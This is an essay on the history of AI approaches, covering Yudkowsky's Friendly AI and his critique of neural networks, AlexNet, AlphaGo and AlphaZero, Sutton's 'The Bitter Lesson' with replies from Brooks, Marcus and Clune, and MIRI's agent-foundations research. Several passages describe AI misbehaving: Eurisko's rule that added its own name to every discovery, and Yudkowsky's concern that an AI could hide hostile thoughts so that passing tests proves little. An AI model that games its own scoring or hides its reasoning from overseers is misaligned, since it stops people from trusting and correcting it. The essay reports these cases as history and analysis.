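Researchers who argued over Cyc and neural networks were mostly concerned with which approach would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also asked whether a working machine would be safe. The institute was a non-profit, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design an AI that would stay benevolent even after it became far more intelligent than its makers. In blog posts from 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky went further and attacked the idea of building an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence.

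### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if it was advanced enough to make plans in the real world and it benefited people without harming them. He thought any AI that advanced would probably redesign itself and become superintelligent very quickly, so he ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is weak or believes something false. He compared this caution to a bridge engineer's. A forecast of a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should design the bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

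Yudkowsky divided the work on Friendliness into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular decision right, acquisition means building an AI that can learn what is Friendly, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. He argued that researchers would have to solve acquisition anyway, because an AI that learns badly isn't intelligent enough to need Friendliness. Mistakes in content would be small risks if the AI was able and willing to correct them. That left structure, the design of the AI's goals, as the problem nobody else in AI was going to solve. He expected it to take a lot of thought but at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI.

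Yudkowsky had a real example of a goal system going wrong. Eurisko, the discovery program that Doug Lenat wrote before Cyc, scored its own rules for usefulness and let them alter its code. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat stopped this by putting a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it. Yudkowsky thought the same fix would work for any AI in its early stages, but not for long.

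Eurisko complicates the arguments of both sides. Its makers didn't foresee what it would do, even though it was a symbolic program, but they could read the rule at fault once they looked for it.

Even in 2001, Yudkowsky accepted that a process nobody understood might produce a powerful AI. He imagined copying an AI, mutating the copies at random and keeping whichever played the best chess. With something like 10²⁵ operations a second, he wrote, this "might suffice to evolve a superintelligence". But because the copies were selected only for chess, the mutations would tend to strip out everything that didn't help win games, including any Friendliness the original had. The result might have an instinct to protect its pawns but not its own memory. He didn't know what else it would be like, except that it would probably not be Friendly.

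Yudkowsky therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers first made AI possible. He argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because brute force can replace some of the cleverness, but doesn't help anyone work out how to make the AI Friendly. In March 2001, when a chip performed about a billion operations a second, he thought that building an AI took more genius than making it Friendly. He expected this to reverse as computers improved, until any good programmer might be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe.

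### Five ways to do without understanding

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post that Yudkowsky published in December 2008, begins with a conversation he once had with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how a network works is a fact about the person looking at it, so it can't be the reason the network works. The man then suggested copying the brain instead, since understanding intelligence was too hard. Yudkowsky had heard many proposals of this kind, and he listed five:

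1. Calculate how many operations a human brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait until the Internet is so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it. (Half of his interviewers asked about this.)
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts and let the computer reason about them.
4. Scan the human brain in enough detail to duplicate it part by part.
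5. Simulate natural selection on an enormous computer until a mind evolves.

Each proposal lets people believe they can build AI "even if you don't understand exactly how intelligence works". Yudkowsky conceded that brain scanning and simulated evolution would work given enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. A commenter thought he was making evolution look too slow, since organisms that mix their genes through sex can search much faster than those that rely on mutation alone, and the advantage grows with the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth.

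He seems to have conceded these two and not the others because they repeat something known to have worked. A sufficiently exact copy of a brain will have whatever makes brains intelligent, even if the person copying it doesn't know what that is. A neural network shares only a few features with a brain, and nobody knew whether those were the ones that make brains intelligent.

He used two comparisons to explain why insight was worth waiting for. Someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will find it hard to build a flying machine, but the concept of aerodynamic lift explains how something can fly without being much like a bird. Alchemists memorised many things they could do with acid and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make, but most of them probably never thought that they were missing a theory of atoms and molecules. Once scientists had that theory, the work became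 much easier, and they had a better idea of what was possible.

### The argument in steps

The argument in the post goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who expects a method to produce intelligence needs a reason why it would.
2. People who don't understand intelligence point instead to the method's resemblance to the brain, or to its size, or they say that intelligence will emerge.
3. None of this explains why the method would work. Earthworms have neurons too.
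4. So these people have no right to expect success, although they might succeed anyway.
5. In other sciences, insight has made difficult problems much easier.
6. Someone who built a mind without understanding it couldn't predict that it would do any good.
7. So people should understand intelligence before they build it.

This argument combines three independent claims: that ignorance is no reason to expect success, that insight makes the problem easier, and that nobody can predict a good outcome from a mind they don't understand. Someone could think neural networks were bound to work and still accept the claim about safety. The conclusion also depends on a premise the post doesn't defend, that people can come to understand intelligence before somebody builds it without understanding it.

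Yudkowsky had already argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that the popular explanation of intelligence as "an emergent phenomenon" was a form of ignorance. People who gave this explanation often stopped there, and he thought they had learned nothing, because they could make no new predictions with it. He accepted claims that one thing emerges from another if they came with a specific model, as when general relativity describes exactly how gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime. As a test, he suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence to see whether its meaning changed.

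Many readers replied that they used the word to describe behaviour that nobody planned or directs from the centre, such as that of an ant colony, and to mark a subject for further research. This defence is reasonable, and it covers the way researchers now use the word for abilities that only larger models have. A measurement can show that an ability doesn't fit that definition, but the definition doesn't explain why an ability appeared or predict whether another will follow.

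### Fault with both traditions

In another 2008 post, on whether AI should be logical or connectionist, Yudkowsky said that both sides had mistaken one useful technique for a theory of the mind. Logic is good for checking that a conclusion follows from precise statements, but he said researchers had misused it by filling programs with "suggestively named LISP tokens". These were labels in the programming language LISP, such as "human", and their meaning was mostly in the programmer's head. He didn't expect such programs to reach general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.

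He thought neural networks involved deeper mathematics, and he praised backpropagation for working well on a wide range of problems. But he was annoyed by the marketing of connectionists, who argued that logical AI had failed and that the future therefore belonged to networks. He compared this to unplugging a computer, seeing it stop working, and concluding that the ideal computer would have no processor, no fan and no electricity. He pointed out that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, and he didn't think this proved anything either. He pitied people who proposed a hybrid of the two, as Minsky more or less had, because logic and neural networks are only two of a vast number of possible algorithms.

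Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts and the probabilities that connect them. People can fill in the probabilities by hand or have a program learn them from data, and in either case they can prove that the method follows from the laws of probability. So he did not object to learning itself. When a commenter on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* said that serious researchers had long since moved on from magical thinking to statistical learning, Yudkowsky largely agreed. He liked statistical learning because its researchers can often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. He said his complaint was about the start-ups and projects trying to build "true AI".

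This distinction is more useful than the one between designing and training, but it leaves out Gyges's point that someone can understand a learning algorithm without understanding what it has learned. That problem doesn't arise with a small Bayesian network, because each probability belongs to a fact that a person can name.

### Insight or a mass of details

The claim that insight makes AI easier assumes that there is a compact insight to find. One of the first commenters on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* doubted this, writing that not every problem has to yield to insight and that AI might well require a lot of parameter tuning for reasons nobody understands. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that some systems are just "a mass of details" and can be mastered only by mastering the details. He added that anyone counting on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many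 AI would need.

Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then ask separately whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. The questions are separate, but his case needs the answer to both to be yes, because an insight that takes a century to find is no help if someone else can build the machine without it in twenty years.

Another commenter replaced "intelligence" with "consciousness" throughout the post. The new version said that researchers had wasted decades trying to build AI without solving the mystery of consciousness. The commenter thought this was plainly wrong, although the reasoning was the same. Yudkowsky said he would accept the new version as a criticism of people trying to build an artificial consciousness. His reply answers the objection as worded, but people can build some things without a theory of them, and the post never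 gave a way to tell in advance which things those are.

Hanson had made a fuller case against insight a week earlier, during a long debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. They and their colleagues later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had made it before he started "wasting his life on Cyc". He thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what its maker had learned from it. Lenat had concluded that researchers overrate architecture, and that programs learn slowly because they know so little. If Lenat was right, a clever redesign was also less likely to turn an AI into a superintelligence overnight, which was what Yudkowsky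 feared.

Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, whatever architecture they used. He also thought that an AI able to use Cyc would come well before one able to use ordinary human writing. It happened the other way round. Hanson was right that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but language models learned it from web pages, papers and books, without anyone translating it into logic first.

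A comment on MinibearRex's later repost of Hanson's *I Heart CYC* was closer to the truth than either of them. The commenter wrote that people learn almost everything they know within one lifetime, starting from a set of instructions smaller than many existing programs. If existing architectures really were good enough, the more likely reason that AIs learned slowly was that computers weren't yet powerful enough.

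### What became of the five routes

Nobody has scanned a human brain and run the copy, or evolved a mind from scratch, the two routes that Yudkowsky conceded might work. Cyc never learned to teach itself. The Internet did not become intelligent on its own, although its text became the main training material for language models. The first proposal on his list, an enormous computer running neural network algorithms, has gone furthest.

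But besides a computer as fast as a brain, the laboratories had an objective, predicting the next token, that rewards a model for learning almost anything people write about. They had also measured how the error falls as models grow. A network of the same size trained only to play chess would not have learned to write computer code. The people who built these systems had no theory of intelligence, but they understood some of what makes learning work.

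They also had a much more efficient search method than simulated evolution. Random mutation has to try a change to find out whether it helps, whereas backpropagation calculates in one pass which way to move every weight. In his post on connectionism, Yudkowsky warned readers not to underestimate the computing power needed to improve a network by random changes, which he called doing things "the truly stupid way". Backpropagation turned out to need far less. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion operations, or roughly 10²⁴. In 2001 Yudkowsky had imagined a machine evolving a superintelligence, and that machine could do the same number of operations in a tenth of a second. Olmo 3 is not a superintelligence, so he may have been right about how much computation evolving one would take,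 but he didn't foresee how much people could achieve with far less.

Ignorance is still no reason to expect success, but people can have good reasons to expect it long before they understand what they are building. The Montgolfier brothers wrongly believed that smoke lifted their hot-air balloon, but they had seen fabric rise over a fire and could build and test, and the balloon flew. A steady trend across networks of many sizes is the same kind of evidence.

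The claim that insight could save a lot of work is harder to judge, because nobody has found a theory of intelligence to compare with trained networks. Training a network takes far more text than a child hears, as one would expect if the claim were true. Even so, training networks has so far been quicker than waiting for such a theory.

Yudkowsky's claim about safety has held up best, though he overstated it. People can predict something about a mind they don't understand by watching how it behaves, which is why developers test their models, but a test covers only the situations in it. In 2001 Yudkowsky also advised designers to assume that they could not see what an AI was thinking, and that it would probably succeed in hiding hostile thoughts if it tried. Good behaviour in a test would then prove very little. His solution at the time was a goal system that people understood well enough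 to trust without watching every thought, but nobody has built one.

### The dispute over his record on neural networks

When language models became capable, people began to argue about whether Yudkowsky had predicted that they would not. The question matters to them because he is one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone, and many readers rely on his judgement. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that readers should be wary of relying on it. His examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence include an early prediction that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and another that Yudkowsky's own team would be able to develop AGI before 2010. By the standard of the 2008 posts, nobody had a right to make the second prediction.

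The critics quote a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping for it to walk. He called copying one feature of the brain and expecting the rest to follow "science by voodoo doll". He imagined someone assembling a large, complicated network and waiting for intelligence to emerge, then added: "And nothing happens. Why should it?" The critics also quote his comment "I'm no fan of neurons". They read the comparison with aerodynamic lift as a claim about what would work, which had little to do with safety.

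Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was attacking a bad argument, and that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Resembling a brain doesn't make a network intelligent, and that resemblance isn't why today's models work either. They point out that when the man in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* said that networks solve problems mysteriously, Yudkowsky didn't deny that they solve them, but said, "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good." They also say that nearly everyone misjudged the timing, since the best networks of 2008 could do little more than win contests at reading handwritten digits. They name Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, as the exception, because he expected human-level AI by the mid-2020s.

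Part of the quarrel has been about how the Wright brothers developed their aeroplane. Yudkowsky had written that they calculated it would fly without considering its likeness to a bird. A critic replied that their most important invention, steering by twisting the wings, came directly from watching birds, and that they relied much more on wind-tunnel tests of wings than on theory. A defender answered that the tests could have given them their confidence, wherever the idea came from. Both the critic and the defender seem right, and neither describes the Wrights as starting from a complete theory of flight.

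The defenders are right that Yudkowsky never ruled neural networks out. He said that believing in one of the five routes was "not necessarily false", and his 2001 example of an evolved chess player shows that he was concerned from the beginning about the danger of an AI nobody understands. But neural networks weren't one of the two routes he singled out as certain to work eventually. Someone who read only these posts would have been surprised by what happened after 2012, and the critics are right to count that against him as a forecaster.

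Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the point. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled telling people that stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, would not lead all the way to AGI. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected that approach to go, and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He had thought at least one more discovery would have to come first. Transformers date from 2017, so strictly speaking he was withdrawing forecasts he made after that, not his 2008 posts.

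In a talk the same year, he described AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers" that people nudge until they "inexplicably start working". He guessed that this method would produce something smarter than humanity after at most two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer. He opposed it as strongly as he had in 2008, and for the same reason: nobody understood what it produced.

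## Learning overtakes hand-built knowledge, 2012 to 2019

When Yudkowsky wrote his posts in 2008, neural networks were still a minority interest in AI. In 2012 a network won the leading contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and by the end of 2017 programs built around networks had taught themselves to play Go and chess better than any person. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that these results followed a pattern seen throughout the history of AI, in which methods that use a lot of computation overtake methods built on human knowledge.

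### AlexNet against hand-designed features

The ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest, gave each team about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "leopard" or "container ship". A program had five guesses for each new photograph and made an error if none was right. In the strongest entries until 2012, people designed the features and a learning algorithm worked out how to use them to tell categories apart. One popular feature, SIFT, picks out distinctive points in a picture and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions around them.

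In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the whole system instead. Their network, now called AlexNet, had five convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the picture, and three fully connected layers. Training its 60 million parameters took five or six days on two graphics cards. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which combined several hand-designed features. Two of the seven networks had first been trained on a larger collection of images, but the other five averaged together still had an error rate of only 16.4%.

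AlexNet's first layer learned to detect patches of colour and edges at various angles, much like the features people had been designing by hand. The network was recognisably a larger version of the one LeCun's team had used to read cheques. Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning* that more data and computing power had finally made such networks practical.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go was a harder test for hand-built knowledge than chess because nobody had found a good formula for judging a position. Programs that combined hand-written features with random sampling of possible games had reached only a strong amateur level. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, added two neural networks in its program AlphaGo. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. The other learned to predict who would win. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan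 Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

AlphaGo still relied on people for its expert games, for some of the features it used to describe the board, and for the rules that played out quick trial games to the end ("rollouts"). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed all three. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that starts with random weights and learns as follows:

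1. Given a position, the network outputs a probability P for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. The program searches ahead, simulating 1,600 lines of play. At each point it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average result found so far and U = c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move).
3. It plays one of the moves that the search visited most, and continues until the game ends with a winner, z.
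4. Gradient descent changes the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and v moves closer to z.

U steers the search toward promising moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.5 and 80 visits scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81, or 0.57. A move with P = 0.2, Q = 0.4 and 5 visits scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 10 ÷ 6, or 0.73, so the search tries that one next. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can keep learning from a slightly stronger player.

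DeepMind's team compared the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Version | Human knowledge besides the rules | Best-known result | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Expert games, features, rollouts | Beat Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Expert games, features, rollouts | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Expert games, features, rollouts | Beat top professionals 60–0, 2017 | 4,858 |
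| AlphaGo Zero | The board's grid and symmetries | Beat Master 89–11, 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat the Lee version 100–0 after three days of training. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh saw this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce much stronger programs than human expertise can. But Zero differed from the Lee version in several ways at once. Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as Zero but kept the human games, features and rollouts. Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which was itself rated 1,119 points above the Lee version, although Master and the Lee version both relied on human knowledge.

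So removing human knowledge accounts for no more than about a quarter of the improvement from Lee to Zero. Most of the rest came from better engineering. In a separate test, connecting the network's layers differently added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Still, learning from human games had become a handicap. The team trained an identical network to imitate experts, and it predicted their moves more accurately than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

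*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero with most of the Go-specific parts removed. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which is not true in chess. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and it used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), though it trained a separate network for each game.

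AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, a champion program that scored positions with hand-written features such as king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Some chess programmers complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match whose results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

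*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. "General" here means playing three board games in which both players can see everything and a computer can simulate any move perfectly.

### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a much broader conclusion. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues roughly as follows:

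1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers who wait slightly longer than a typical project will have far more of it.
2. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like one of the only ways to improve a system.
3. Building in knowledge helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge gets in the way, because it complicates the system and takes up time that could have gone into general methods.
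4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
5. Breakthroughs therefore come from search and learning on a large scale, so people should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge.

The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy putting their own understanding into a program and don't like to see it outperformed. Sutton also thinks the work of writing in knowledge never ends. People's ideas about space, objects and other agents are complex because the world is complex. He wants machines that can discover such things for themselves.

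Cyc fits this account well, though Sutton doesn't mention it. His own examples are chess, Go, speech and vision.

### Whether his four cases support him

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, assuming that each side would choose its best option, and skipped lines that could not affect its decision. If one move guaranteed Deep Blue a position worth +1, and the opponent could answer another move with a reply that left Deep Blue at −2, it could reject the second move without checking the remaining replies. Its purpose-built chips let it examine up to about 200 million positions a second.

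Sutton describes Deep Blue as a victory for search over human understanding of chess. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that it was a victory for both, because Deep Blue judged positions with about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One gave a rook about half credit for an open file if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

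Nielsen guesses that something like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. At peak speed, those chips could do several hundred thousand times as many operations per second as the fastest supercomputer of 1997, which would have needed centuries to do the same work. Even so, chess programs have since moved toward the learned methods Sutton favours. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written scoring of positions in 2023, though it kept many chess-specific shortcuts in its search.

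Go is better evidence for Sutton's view, because self-play and search overtook decades of hand-written Go knowledge. But the most successful programs before AlphaGo already relied on search, and AlphaGo itself first learned from human games.

Sutton's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He says that statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. These methods were hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with some probability of producing a particular sound. Sutton is right about the long-term trend, but he simplifies the early history. Harpy, the program that met DARPA's target in 1976, was a hybrid that combined hand-written rules of grammar and pronunciation into one large network of possible sentences and searched it for the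 best match. Systems that learned their probabilities from recordings became dominant in the 1980s, and deep networks overtook them about thirty years later.

Vision is the clearest case of learned features replacing designed ones, and AlexNet's lead of eleven percentage points is hard to explain any other way. But Sutton admits that modern vision networks still use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and later in the essay he lists symmetries among the things people shouldn't build in. Convolution builds in a symmetry, the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture.

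### Brooks and the human work that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that human ingenuity had moved into the choice of architecture, the training procedure and the labels on the data. Brooks thought that making a network learn what convolution builds in would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude".

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google partly answered this question in 2020, when they tried transformers on images with very little built-in knowledge about pictures. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but slightly better after 300 million. The advantage of convolution disappeared with more data, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. Brooks was right that doing without convolution has a drawback, but it was mainly the need for more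 training data.

Brooks's point about labels is weaker. A label records that a photograph shows a leopard, but not how to recognise one, and AlexNet's rivals had the same labels. People still had to label more than a million photographs, though, and he is right to take that work into account.

He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. He wrote that people don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red, whereas the network had no built-in way to recognise a colour under different lighting. This may be part of the explanation, but the researchers had designed the tape to fool a network, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary errors.

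Brooks's last objections were that chips were improving more slowly and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. Nielsen expected the chip slowdown to weaken Sutton's lesson only gradually. He thought computation per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million over the next few decades, and that organisations would become willing to spend far more on training. Spending did rise, although Sutton had expected researchers to get more computation because it became cheaper. The largest models have needed both cheaper computation and enormously larger budgets.

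Nielsen himself objects that "ultimately" is too vague to help anyone choose a method. A researcher with five years of funding may do better with a hybrid, even if Sutton is right about the next fifty years. Nielsen adds that nobody trains a network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once people build in the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems the most useful limit on Sutton's claim, because it separates problems with symmetries that physicists can state exactly from tasks like recognizing a leopard in a picture, where nobody can state exactly what to look for.

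### Marcus and what should be innate

Gary Marcus had argued for more built-in structure a year before Sutton's essay. In one of his experiments from the 1990s, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so they never learned to switch on the last output. A person would have understood the rule as "copy the number". Marcus concluded that networks handle new cases well only when they resemble the training examples, and he recommended combining networks with symbolic methods.

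Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a mind as a function of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", and Marcus objected that its programmers had given it the rules, convolution, the symmetries of the board and a tree search. The search added more than 2,000 points to the program's Elo rating. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

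Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero, with its built-in search, was not a blank slate. This does not count against Sutton, who names search as one of the two methods people should build in. Marcus and Sutton do disagree about ten things that Marcus thinks AI may need from the start, including objects, places, paths, causality and a way of weighing costs against benefits. Sutton gives objects and space as examples of what to leave out. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, told Marcus in a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus noted that LeCun's own convolution supplies one of them.

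He admitted that his positive case was weaker than his criticism, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many problems. He also thought DeepMind would probably need more built-in machinery to handle both board games and Atari video games than it had used for either. That guess soon proved wrong. In November 2019 DeepMind described MuZero, which used one algorithm for both. MuZero kept the search but replaced the programmed rules with a model of the game that it had learned itself, as Sutton would have recommended, and it matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go.

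Marcus also wrote in 2018 that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions easily, without built-in modules for objects or causes.

### Clune's two paths

Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory, thought that even most deep learning researchers were still designing minds by hand. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls this the manual path. Researchers first find all the building blocks of intelligence, then fit them together. He lists 58 candidates, including convolution, attention, planning and theory of mind, and says the list is far from complete. The second phase worried him more. Parts that work well alone can interfere with one another, and 58 parts make 1,653 pairs, without counting larger combinations. He thought fitting them together might take a team the size of the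 Apollo programme, whereas AI research rewards small groups for publishing several papers a year.

On the other path, people build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the design as well. It needs three things:

- **A search for architectures.** By 2019 automatic searches had already found networks that beat the best human designs on ImageNet.
- **Learning how to learn.** One method looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to master a new task.
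- **Automatic creation of training environments.** Clune considered this the hardest and least studied part. Self-play creates ever stronger opponents, but no amount of playing Go will teach a program to write poetry.

He argued that rewarding intelligence directly would not solve the problem of environments. Anyone who tried to evolve intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests would learn nothing, because every bacterium would score zero.

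Clune preferred this path mainly for two reasons. Learned systems had replaced designed ones in one area after another, and he expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems. Evolution had also shown that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, as Yudkowsky had pointed out, and Clune left open how to manage with less. He thought his path was somewhat more likely to succeed first, but that the manual path would produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. He wanted people to pursue both, partly because an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a machine that nobody understood.

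Language models followed neither path exactly. People still choose most of the architecture, but they didn't have to assemble dozens of separate modules, because one fairly uniform network learned to do many of the jobs on Clune's list. The models also became useful without anyone having to invent a way of generating environments, because people had already written an enormous amount of varied text.

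### Sutton against language models

Many people regard language models as the best example of the bitter lesson because they improved so much with more computation, a trend that researchers later described with scaling laws. Sutton questioned this view in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they are also a way to put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is overtaken by one that doesn't.

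In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel summarized Sutton's view that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture that learns continually. A week later, in the podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted many of Sutton's criticisms but defended imitation as a complement to reinforcement learning.

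The history of AlphaGo supports both of them. AlphaGo Master began by imitating people, then learned by self-play and beat the best professionals 60–0, so starting from human examples did not limit it to human-level play. AlphaGo Zero then did better without human examples. Language models have been trained more like Master, with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Zero could play millions of games in a perfect simulation of Go, but no such simulation exists for most of what people do.

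In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his former student Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows. Sutton also says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In July 2026 he and Javed started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. It aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Brooks had once cited that figure, the power used by the human brain, in arguing against Sutton.

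The company takes its name from Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill that takes many steps, such as getting to another room. The agent would set itself smaller problems, learn an option for solving each one, and learn what each option leads to, so that it could plan in large steps. People would design this process but not what the agent learns through it. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton presented the design at a conference in China that month and acknowledged that it cannot yet be built. Sutton said AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

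## The search for a designed alternative to deep learning, 2014 to 2020

While other researchers trained networks to recognise pictures and play Go, Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, tried to develop the understanding of intelligence that he had called for in 2008. It began with the theory of ideal reasoning. In 2017 it also started looking for a replacement for gradient descent, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost most of their hope in that project.

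### An agenda for reliable agents

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that testing could never justify enough confidence in a machine smarter than its makers. They described a genetic algorithm used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution, and a superintelligent machine could find far stranger ones.

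Researchers seeking a designed alternative to deep learning wanted to know what problem an intelligent machine solves, and why a particular machine should be expected to solve it. They thought people could start on the first question right away, but the second had to wait until there was a machine to study. Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described the game as a tree of moves and replies that a program could search. No computer can build the whole tree, but the idea explains what a practical program such as Deep Blue approximates.

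MIRI gave the name "highly reliable agent design" to its search for a similar account of general intelligence. It had four topics:

- **Realistic world-models.** How should a program learn about a world that contains the program itself?
- **Decision theory.** Which action is best when other agents can predict it? Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma will always make the same choice, so they do better if both cooperate. Standard causal reasoning tells each to betray the other, because neither can affect what the other does.
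- **Logical uncertainty.** How should a program reason about the consequences of what it knows when it has no time to work them out?
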